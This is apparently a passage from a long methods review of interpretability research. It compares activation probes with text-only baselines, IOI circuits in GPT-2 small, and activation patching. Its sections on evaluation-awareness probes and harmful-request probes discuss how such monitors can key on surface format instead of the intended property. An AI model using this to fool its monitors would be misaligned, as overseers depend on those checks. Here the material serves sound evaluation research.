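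Those two are hard to separate because the name determines how the model answers, much as the repeated name determines the answer in IOI. The drop for the original method has other possible causes. A model that has to learn two groups of names may follow the two rules less consistently than one that has to learn only "Alice" and "Bob". More names also make the normal activations more varied, so an abnormal one is harder to detect. A classifier that saw only the name, with the same split into training and test names, would show how well a name alone predicts its group.

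### When the string does as well as the probe

*Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for another task, deciding whether names written in two different scripts refer to the same entity. A baseline that used only the surface form of the names reached balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.933 and 0.946, compared with 0.925 and 0.942 for an activation probe. Because these scores are so close, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the probe relies on anything beyond the spelling.

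The study also used a set in which the wrong pairs were about as similar in spelling as the right ones. The baseline failed on 49 items in this set instead of 16, which left more cases where a probe could be useful. The matching was partial because the most similar pairs had no suitable counterparts.

### Name order before any training

Test pairs can contain the same words and still leave a cue that changes the conclusion. He et al. tested whether a model's activations contain the answer to a task before the model can express it. They trained probes on Pythia-6.9B at 32 points during its training and compared them with the model's own choices between the right and wrong answers. On their IOI pairs, which contain the same words in a different order, the probe was accurate long before the model's own choices were. Taken alone, this result seems to show that the model has knowledge it can't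 yet use.

The probe's 92.8% accuracy on the untrained, randomly initialized model undermines that reading. Training raised accuracy to 100%, a gain of only about seven points.

He and colleagues have stronger evidence from subject–verb agreement, as in "The keys to the cabinet", where the model has to choose between "are" and "is". A probe scored 60% on the untrained model and 93% after 512 of the 143,000 training steps, when the model's own choices were still at 50%. Because the probe started near chance, they use agreement as the basis for their claim that information becomes available before the model expresses it.

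## How text-only and activation classifiers compare on other tasks

Anyone with the templates for a set of prompts can list their surface cues in advance. Ordinary questions and conversations contain too many cues to list, so researchers usually train a classifier on the text to find the useful ones. The classifier's score depends on how well the words predict the label and on what that type of classifier can learn.

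In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) also used such classifiers to check 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models. The classifiers predicted the right answers from simple text features, mainly single words and pairs of adjacent words. The predictions were scored with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa exceeded 0.2 on nine benchmarks and 0.6 on a few, including one about corporate lobbying. Some families of language models also did better on the questions that the text classifier got right, but Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues did not consider this conclusive, because those questions might be easier.

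### Labels that the words almost give away

Several published studies of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize a test, scored activation probes on the same 400 prompts, each labeled as testing or deployment. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tested how well the text alone predicts these labels. A classifier that counted 725 different words had an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts, while one that used only prompt length had 0.595. When the labels were shuffled, the word classifier fell to 0.515. Five of the 400 prompts were repeats, but keeping repeats in the same fold lowered the score only from 0.994 to 0.993.

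The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real user requests. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated testing, while "write", "message" and "me" indicated deployment. A researcher who checked only length would have found a weak cue and might have gone ahead with the set. Trimming the set until length no longer predicted the class would have left the multiple-choice wording in place.

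These scores do not show that a text classifier beats the published probes, because the classifier was trained on prompts from the same set, with the same labels, while the probes were built from a separate set of contrasting prompts, as Noël points out. Each probe is a direction, the average difference between a model's activations on paired prompts. Noël instead evaluates the probes by randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, which removes the direction's meaning but leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

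The published score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. For Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.190, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.69. The random-sign directions averaged 0.220 with one prompt format and 0.203 with another. Across four models and both formats, they scored 70% to 116% of the published score. Choosing the best of dozens of layers can produce a high score by chance, and the classes differ so much in format that any direction related to format will separate them. Noël concludes that a high score on this set is weak evidence of evaluation awareness, but does not conclude that models lack it.

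A set matched for length can still have this flaw. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, compared benchmark questions with the opening messages of real chatbot conversations. The questions had a median length of 248 characters and the messages 113, so Devbunova sampled messages to match the questions' length distribution, which left 1,076 prompts in each class. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B labeled 98.8% of the questions and none of the messages as evaluation. But when a language model rewrote messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems, the probe labeled 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluation.

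Devbunova then trained a probe on both formats in both classes, and its error rate on the rewritten messages fell to 7.2%. Devbunova takes this to mean that the probe learned the intended distinction. That may be right, but the groups still come from different sources. For example, the informal evaluation prompts are opening lines from a dialogue comprehension test and are shorter than the chatbot messages. A text-only classifier trained on the same groups would show how well these source differences predict the class.

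Text-only and activation classifiers can also score similarly when trained on the same data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The activation probes were over 98% accurate, and a naive Bayes classifier using short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%. They took this as evidence that the probes rely on surface patterns, but similar accuracy alone cannot establish that.

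Their next experiment is more convincing. They replaced the harmful content of the test requests but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original requests labeled 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful.

### When the probe beats a strong baseline

On some tasks the probe clearly wins even though the text baseline is already strong. Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education research, sorts questions into six levels by the kind of thinking they require, from remembering a fact to creating something new. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, took 1,128 questions that already had these labels, 188 for each level, and compared several classifiers:

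| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (chance) | 16.7% |
| Sentence embeddings | 62% |
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | 73% |
| Activations | about 90% |

They found no significant difference in length between the levels, although the p-value of 0.053 was barely above the usual threshold. They conclude that the activations contain information about the level that simple features of the wording do not capture. Part of their evidence is that the probe mostly confused neighboring levels, while the baselines' errors were more scattered.

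The probe's 17-point lead over word counts could come from the language model representing similar verbs in similar ways. Questions about remembering often begin with "define", and questions about creating with "design". A word-count classifier with fewer than 1,000 training questions has to learn each verb separately and learns nothing about verbs missing from the training set. A language model already represents "devise" and "design" as similar, so a probe can apply what it learns about "design" to rarer verbs like "devise" without detecting what kind of thinking a question requires.

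Two details fit this explanation. In models with 32 to 36 layers, accuracy reached 90% by layer 2 in one model, layer 4 in two others and layer 11 in the fourth. The probe also repeatedly confused applying and creating, two levels that are far apart. Raimondi and Gabbrielli attribute this to both often being phrased as instructions, and they acknowledge that the probe's success could partly reflect regularities in how people word questions.

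Questions whose wording suggests the wrong level would be a better test. For example, "Define a new sorting method for this data" starts with a verb associated with remembering but asks for something new. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses this approach to study whether activations reveal which capabilities a request requires. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the targeted property 79.1% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers on word sequences or sentence embeddings. This lead rules out more surface-cue explanations than a lead on ordinary questions would, but only those based on cues the designers made misleading.

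Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, studied the written reasoning that language models produce when solving math problems. They divided it into passages and labeled each with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, breaking a problem into parts or doing arithmetic. GPT-5 assigned the labels and matched the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled passages. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the eight operations:

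| Model | Position in the reasoning only | Words of the passage only | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The column for words gives the score of the better of two text classifiers, one using raw word counts and the other TF-IDF. The probe beats it by 0.04 to 0.10. On a second measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, the text classifier slightly outperformed the probe for breaking a problem into parts, because the models use stock phrases when they do this.

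Jeong and colleagues also tested the probe on passages whose words should mislead it. They compared each passage with two others, one with similar words but a different operation and one with different words but the same operation. The probe's score for the original passage was typically closer to its score for the passage with the same operation. This held for all eight operations, though the evidence was weak for three. In a second test, on passages that contained words typical of another operation, the probe for Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.919. This test is less demanding than it seems, because a passage with one misleading word can contain many others that a text classifier could use to find the right label.

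The comparison in the table also gives the activations an advantage. The text classifiers saw only the words of the passage, while the activations depend on everything before it, including the problem and the earlier steps. The signal for the passage's operation weakened when Jeong and colleagues prevented the passage's first token from attending to the 30 tokens before it. A text classifier that also had the preceding steps and the position might close part of the gap.

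### Choosing the baseline

A probe's advantage depends on the baseline. The probe in *Confidence Without Cause* beat weighted word counts by 0.11 in AUROC. But adding activations to a model that combined several non-activation predictors raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of only 0.067 (interval −0.001 to +0.137). The paper recommends this paired comparison as the default because it shows whether activations improve prediction enough to justify getting access to them.

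Running several text baselines makes it less likely that the chosen one is unusually weak. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compares four inputs: single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and length alone. The character sequences did best, so they became the baseline. They can capture parts of words, such as shared endings, which a word counter would have to learn separately for each word.

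The comparison also depends on the amount of training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text reached an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labeled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A text classifier has to learn from the labels which words matter, while a probe uses activations from a language model that learned how words relate to one another during pretraining. When labels are scarce, a probe may outperform a text classifier only because of this pretraining.

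The same paper found that word counts did worse on sentiment, and it attributes this to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine. Its classifier also counted adjacent word pairs, so it could have learned "not bad" from enough examples, but it could not have learned longer constructions this way. A probe that handles longer constructions better uses information that the baseline cannot represent, but that information may be about grammar rather than the writer's attitude.

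### A ceiling for methods that ignore order

Researchers can sometimes calculate the best score that any classifier of a given kind could get. In a 2026 experiment, researchers ran about 4,000 invented login sessions through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and trained a probe to predict the state of the account after each event. Three failed logins lock the account, and logging out resets the failure count. The transcripts never name the state, so a reader has to work it out from the events.

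Some sets of events lead to different states depending on their order:

| Events in order | State at the end |
|---|---|
| Failed login, successful login, logout | Logged out, no failures |
| Successful login, logout, failed login | Logged out, one failure |

A method that ignores order must give both sessions the same answer. If six test sessions follow the first sequence and four follow the second, its best answer is "no failures", which is right for six of the ten. To find the highest accuracy such a method can reach on a whole test set, a researcher groups the cases that contain the same events, counts how many cases in each group have that group's most common state, adds up these counts and divides by the total number of cases. This is the same calculation as the earlier one for surface counts, but it uses event counts instead of name and token counts.

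When the events alone left more than one state possible, no method that ignored their order could exceed 60.4% accuracy. The probe scored 80.8% on these cases, and a text classifier trained on the words of the transcript scored 53%. Over all cases, the probe scored 88.6% and the text classifier 76.9%.

The 60.4% ceiling is stronger evidence than the trained classifier's 53%. The 53% shows what one classifier learned from one training set, which leaves open whether a better one would have matched the probe. The ceiling applies to every rule that uses only the events and how often each occurred, regardless of the rule's complexity or how much data it has. It also gives such rules an advantage, because it takes the best answer for each group from the test labels, which a real classifier would not have.

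A rule that uses order can exceed the ceiling without tracking the whole session. In the example above, the last event is enough to tell the two states apart. A script that followed the login rules would be right every time. The probe's lead therefore shows that the activations contain information about order, but not that the model tracks the account's exact state.

The probe did badly when the state depended on counting. To distinguish two failed logins from a locked account, a reader has to know whether there was a third failure. When the researchers limited the choice to these two states, the probe was right in only 50.8% of the cases where the events alone did not determine the answer.

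The probe recognized the state "two failures" 82% of the time right after a failed login but only 10% of the time after five to eight uneventful turns, when it mostly predicted a locked account. The researchers took this to mean that the model becomes more certain of a lockout as the session continues. But the probe may instead have learned a surface cue. A locked account allows few further actions, so long uneventful stretches after a failed login may be more common when the account is locked.

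### When agreement is a finding

A text-only classifier that matches a probe usually weakens claims about the activations. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method in which a similar match helps to explain the model. It starts from an interpretation, here a claim that a particular activation holds a particular quantity, and works in four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
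2. Find an activation that seems to hold the quantity. To test it, patch the activation from one input into another and check whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts.
3. Repeat this for every pair of inputs, in both directions, and look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs pass.
4. Train classifiers to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate the expression "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons between tokens in the prompt. One activation seemed to hold the final answer, but swapping it gave the predicted result only about 78% of the time. The swaps worked mostly on inputs where "A and B" was false. On those inputs the answer equals C, so an activation that holds only C appears to hold the answer.

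They then trained one classifier on hand-labeled truth values of A, B and C, and another on SAE features. Both classifiers predicted the group of new inputs well, and their predictions largely agreed.

This agreement is informative because the group labels come from the model's behavior. Researchers label IOI and ABC prompts by their text, so a text rule that predicts those labels shows only how the dataset was built. Here the labels depend on what happens when activations are moved from one run to another, and there may be no simple property of the inputs that predicts them. When there is one, it describes plainly where the interpretation fails, as the word "keys" described where GPT-2 small failed on IOI.

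The agreement does not prove that the SAE classifier relies on "A and B", because features that vary with it would lead to the same predictions. To test the description directly, Li and colleagues added "A and B" to the interpretation as a separate quantity and found an activation where swaps almost always gave the predicted result.

The two classifiers differed on another task, in which Gemma-2 2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and had to answer who filled a particular container. The interpretation was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Swaps worked mainly when the question was about one of the first three statements or the last one.

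Li and colleagues used each classifier to select prompts for which the interpretation should hold. Within the selected group, 90% of swaps worked when the classifier used only the statement's position, and 98% worked when it used SAE features. They conclude that the model's representations distinguish prompts where the interpretation works from those where it fails. However, other properties of the text, such as the names or containers, might explain the difference. A classifier can also raise its score by leaving out doubtful prompts, so a fairer comparison would use groups of equal size.

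## What interventions and changed prompts add

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by changing the activation and checking whether the answer changes. They can also change the prompt so that counting names no longer identifies the answer.

### One pair of prompts, step by step

Take the ABBA prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The usual measure is the logit difference,

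D = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

Wang and colleagues found an average D of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. To ablate one attention head, a researcher follows four steps:

1. Run the prompt and record D.
2. Run many ABC prompts from the same template and average the head's output at the chosen token position.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the head's output with that average and let the later layers recompute.
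4. Record the new D. The fall in D is the head's effect.

Patching uses the activation from a single partner prompt instead of an average. The BABA version, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", is a useful partner because it has the same words, counts and answer. The S-inhibition heads steer later heads away from the second name in the ABBA prompt and away from the first name in the BABA prompt. If a researcher copies the BABA signal into the ABBA run, the later heads should avoid Mary and copy John.

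Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, ran this test by replacing the whole residual stream at the last token after layer 8. They measured the share of the logit difference that the patch removed:

share removed = 1 − (D after patching / D before patching)

A share above 100% means the preference has reversed. The average was 123.6%, and GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher in 54.8% of the patched runs. The two prompts have identical counts, so the patch must have carried information other than the counts, most likely where the repeated name first occurred.

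The same experiments also found information that a probe could read but the model could not use. Each layer of GPT-2 small contains an MLP, which computes 3,072 numbers for each token position separately and compresses them to 768 before adding the result to the residual stream. Changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the larger vector therefore have no effect on later computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found a direction among those dimensions along which ABBA and BABA prompts differed, but patching it removed 0% of the logit difference.

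### What patching inherits from the prompts

A fall in D shows that the output depends on a component, but only for the prompts in the experiment. The result also depends on which prompt supplies the patched activations. An ABC prompt has neither a repeated name nor a right answer, so patching from it removes both. A large effect could therefore come from a head that detects repetition or from one that identifies the recipient. The same ambiguity affects a probe trained on IOI and ABC prompts.

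Wang and colleagues changed one property at a time and found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the name to avoid and the position of its first mention. Position mattered more. When they altered only the position information coming from the duplicate token and induction heads, D fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, D fell less than 8% as much. This route therefore carries mainly the location of the first "John". A count of repeats could not carry this information, because it is the same wherever the first "John" appears.

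Small effects are hard to interpret too. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, D fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. The ablation of the top "keys" feature, described earlier, has the same limitation.

"Interpretability in the Wild" reports that its full circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the original logit difference when every other head was ablated. It also describes a search for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model differently. The largest gap was 3.09 logits, almost as large as the average logit difference, so the circuit leaves out relevant parts of the model.

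### When the right name also repeats

On every IOI prompt, the right answer is the name that appears once. If the indirect object is also repeated, the 2022 algorithm drops both names and has none left to output.

Wang and colleagues tested such passages in their original study by adding a sentence about Mary having a good day. Errors rose to 23.4%, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23 but stayed positive.

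A 2024 study of whether the circuit generalizes used a shorter addition to the standard prompt, "Mary was happy". GPT-2 small still gave the right answer, with about 89% confidence.

A 2026 follow-up used matched pairs to isolate the effect of the extra mention. In one prompt of each pair, the two people go to "Mary Park", and in the other they go to a place with a neutral name, such as "Cedar Park". The rest of the text is identical. Eight templates and 16 pairs of names gave 128 matched pairs:

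| Measure | Neutral place name | Indirect object's name |
|---|---|---|
| Right name preferred | 95.4% | 94.5% |
| Average change in logit difference | – | −0.23 |

The change in accuracy amounts to about one prompt. The fall in the logit difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0024), but the test assumes that the 128 pairs are independent, and they share eight templates.

The fall is only a tenth of the 2.32 logits in the 2022 test. The reason is uncertain because the two experiments used different sentences. In "Mary had a good day", Mary is a person who could be the subject of the next clause, whereas "Mary Park" is a place. That distinction should not matter if GPT-2 small were only counting tokens.

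The duplicate token heads responded to the park's name, placing an average of 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention on the earlier "Mary", compared with at most 0.001 when the park had a neutral name. Most S-inhibition heads nevertheless kept attending to the second "John", so detecting a repeated name is not enough to suppress it. The follow-up did not patch any heads, so it does not show what kept the answer correct.

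These results show that counting alone does not fully describe GPT-2 small. Repetition is still part of the explanation, because a second mention makes the model's predictions less certain.

The simple text rule of choosing the name that was not mentioned last also passes all these tests. It gives Mary for the ordinary prompts, the passages about her good day and the prompts about Mary Park, because "John" is always the last name before the gap. A prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store. John, who had met Mary there, gave a drink to" would separate this rule from the grammatical one. Each name occurs twice, but Mary is both the last name mentioned and the answer.

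### Different signals for the two name orders

Most circuit studies average over many prompts, which can hide differences between prompts. In February 2026, Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly. They started from the components that directly affect the answer and worked backward. For each attention head, they looked for a small set of incoming signals whose removal would reduce the head's attention to a given token below a threshold.

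This produced the separate ABBA and BABA groups for GPT-2 small described earlier. A name mover head in layer 9 appears in both groups but receives very different signals. In the typical BABA prompt, Jack and Kelly go to a garden and Jack gives away a basketball. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover attends to "Kelly" because another head writes a matching signal at the last token. In the typical ABBA prompt, the recipient comes first, so this signal cannot work, and the signals there relate to repetition and parallel structure more generally.

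A counting rule misses this difference, and a circuit averaged over both orders could miss it as well.

A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, so they are less certain than the grouping. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the sampled signals had a description that fitted their strongest examples significantly better than random text. The tracing method also tests what causes a head's attention rather than directly testing what causes the final answer.

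### Heads that only look right

An attention pattern shows what a head does but, like a probe result, does not show that the output depends on it. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this on three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. The 500 prompts in the IOI set all came from one sentence template.

Xu selected the five heads in each model that best matched the name mover pattern, with more attention from the last token to the indirect object than to the subject. Five more heads matched the S-inhibition pattern, with more attention to the subject. Xu then ablated each group and compared the result with ten random groups of five heads from the same layers. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the mean and standard deviation for the random groups:

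| Model | Accuracy before | Name mover pattern | Random heads | S-inhibition pattern | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | +1 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |

In Pythia, ablating the heads that looked like name movers slightly improved accuracy. In OLMo, it reduced accuracy by 17 points, but that drop was within one standard deviation of the result for random groups of heads. These heads clearly mattered more than random ones only in OLMoE.

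The random groups also show why one control is not enough. Xu first compared the 32-point accuracy drop from ablating OLMo's S-inhibition heads with the result for a single random group, which happened to raise accuracy, and called the ratio essentially infinite. Across ten random groups, ablation lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, so the S-inhibition effect is still large, at about five times the control.

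The largest effect came from ablating Pythia's previous token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. This lowered accuracy by 82 points, while the same kind of ablation raised it by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. The ten-group controls do not cover these heads, and many other computations may depend on them, so the result does not show that they are specific to IOI.

A head that seems unimportant on its own can matter in combination with others. When Xu ablated Pythia's name mover and S-inhibition groups together, accuracy fell by 53 points, 20 more than when only the S-inhibition group was ablated, and the average logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47.

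Results also depend on the measure used. Xu counted an answer as correct only if the right name had the highest logit of all tokens. OLMoE met that standard on 58.6% of prompts, but it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.6%. Ablating its S-inhibition heads barely changed accuracy but cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95.

Xu also reports that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on 57% of prompts, far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found. Xu's set-up for that model probably differed from theirs, so the comparison among the three larger models is more useful.

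### Circuits on the model's errors

GPT-2 small's errors can also distinguish it from a counting rule. The rule gives the right name on every IOI prompt, so it agrees with the model exactly when the model is right. A proposed circuit could likewise fail to reproduce any of the model's errors and still score well on average.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested four circuits on IOI prompts, replacing everything outside each circuit with averages. Wang and colleagues had found one of the circuits by hand, and automated methods produced the other three. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts, and the tests used all of these errors and a sample of the prompts it answered correctly.

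| Explanation | Agrees when the model is right | Agrees when the model is wrong | Agrees overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 96.5% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 97.5% |
| Counting rule | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

The last row and the last column are calculations from the published figures. The counting rule has higher overall agreement with GPT-2 small than any of the circuits does, although it does not describe what happens inside the model. Overall agreement is therefore a poor test when errors are this rare.

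When the full model chose the wrong name, the hand-found circuit made the same error 15.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between the two names at random. Since the circuit usually chose the right name in these cases, something outside it must push the model toward the wrong one.

Errors tend to occur when the two logits are close, so a small inaccuracy could change the circuit's choice. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with correct answers with equally small margins. The gap between the two groups shrank in some of their other tasks but remained for every IOI circuit.

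They then looked for the circuit's missing parts. On a new set of 26,000 prompts with 225 errors, adding 63 combinations of heads and token positions to the hand-found circuit raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Adding random heads in the same arrangement gave at most 41.3% agreement on errors, and favoring the subject's name gave 20.4%. Neither a larger circuit nor a general bias therefore fully explains the improvement.

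The object caused some of the errors. For the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced, Zhang and colleagues replaced the object information reaching the added heads with information from the word "snack". This corrected 107 of them. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object can therefore interfere with the suppression of the subject's name, although it has no role in either the counting rule or the 2022 algorithm.

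The names themselves were another source of errors. Restoring the added heads' effect on how name movers find the indirect object reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. In one example, GPT-2 small predicted Vanessa instead of the indirect object, Katie. Katie as the indirect object also caused many of the errors in *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*.

Whether an explanation has to cover such cases depends on its purpose. A commenter on the blog post *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object* argued that an explanation of good performance can treat some variation as noise, but is not enough for understanding failures. A circuit could also reproduce the model's errors through a different mechanism, and Zhang and colleagues describe their test as necessary but not sufficient.

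### The dispute over patching one direction

Replacing a whole activation is an imprecise test, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction within it. They transfer the difference between the two activations along that direction and leave everything else unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a suitable direction by training it until patching along it changes the answer as intended.

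In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that such a direction can be misleading. They used DAS to look for the position of the repeated name in two parts of layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with these results:

| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unusable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
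| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP did not shift the logits toward the wrong name, but patching one direction within it removed almost half the logit difference. The paper explains this with a small network that copies its input x. The network's hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0.

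Patching from input 5 to input 1 along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally changes the hidden layer from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works as if this direction carried the input to the output, but in normal use only the third number does. The first number differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses that difference to change the second number, which is otherwise inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda called this an interpretability illusion and argued that the MLP direction in GPT-2 small was an example.

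Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, objected first to the test for an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The test removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and checks whether the patch still works. They calculated that in the small network, the third number, which really carries the input, would also fail this test, because patching from 5 to 1 after the removal gives 1.8 instead of 5.

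That figure comes from leaving the shortened direction at less than unit length. Rescaling it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, makes the output 5 again, but the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. The test therefore does not distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports the doubts raised in the reply about the test but not the reply's calculation. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where deleting the unusable part removed most of the MLP direction's effect but only a little of the residual stream direction's.

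Wu and colleagues also objected to the measure, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the logit difference without changing the answer. They regarded reversing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had anticipated this objection and argued that three components with such an effect would together reverse the answer. The average logit difference was also about 3.5, so removing 46.7% of it is a much larger change than the one in Wu and colleagues' example.

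The two groups agreed on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and reversed about 4% of answers with the MLP direction and 70% with the residual stream direction. They also expected directions like the one in the MLP to be common, but considered them facts about how networks represent information, not illusions. For name prompts, the lesson is to patch the whole component as well, because if that has no effect, success along one trained direction is weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

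### Whether an effect carries over

Circuit explanations combine effects that researchers usually measure one component at a time. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (November 2026), Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan asked when this is justified. For example, changing a name mover's output might lower D by 1 on its own but have a different effect after a change to an S-inhibition head earlier in the circuit.

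Patching each head separately cannot settle this. When a researcher patches the earlier head, the name mover recomputes its output, so the two changes never vary independently. The missing measurements require fixing the name mover's output while changing the earlier head. An invented example shows the calculation:

| | Name mover unchanged | Name mover changed |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition head unchanged | D = 3.5 | D = 2.5 |
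| S-inhibition head changed | D = 3.0 | D = 2.3 |

The name mover's effect is −1.0 in the first row and −0.7 in the second, so it does not carry over exactly.

Kadu and colleagues made these measurements for 12 pairs of heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The typical discrepancy was 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect, although the largest in a run was typically 17.4%. They then registered two limits on the size of the discrepancy and tested 24 new prompts. The discrepancies stayed within both limits in all eight templates.

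They still call the result exploratory because a planned comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive. Most of the discrepancies for those heads were too small to distinguish from numerical error.

S-inhibition heads are supposed to work mainly by changing where the name mover attends, and fixing the name mover's output also blocks this route. The result therefore supports adding the two heads' direct contributions to the answer, but does not test how one head influences the other. The new prompts came from the 2022 templates, so it is also unknown whether the effects would add up the same way when the correct name repeats.
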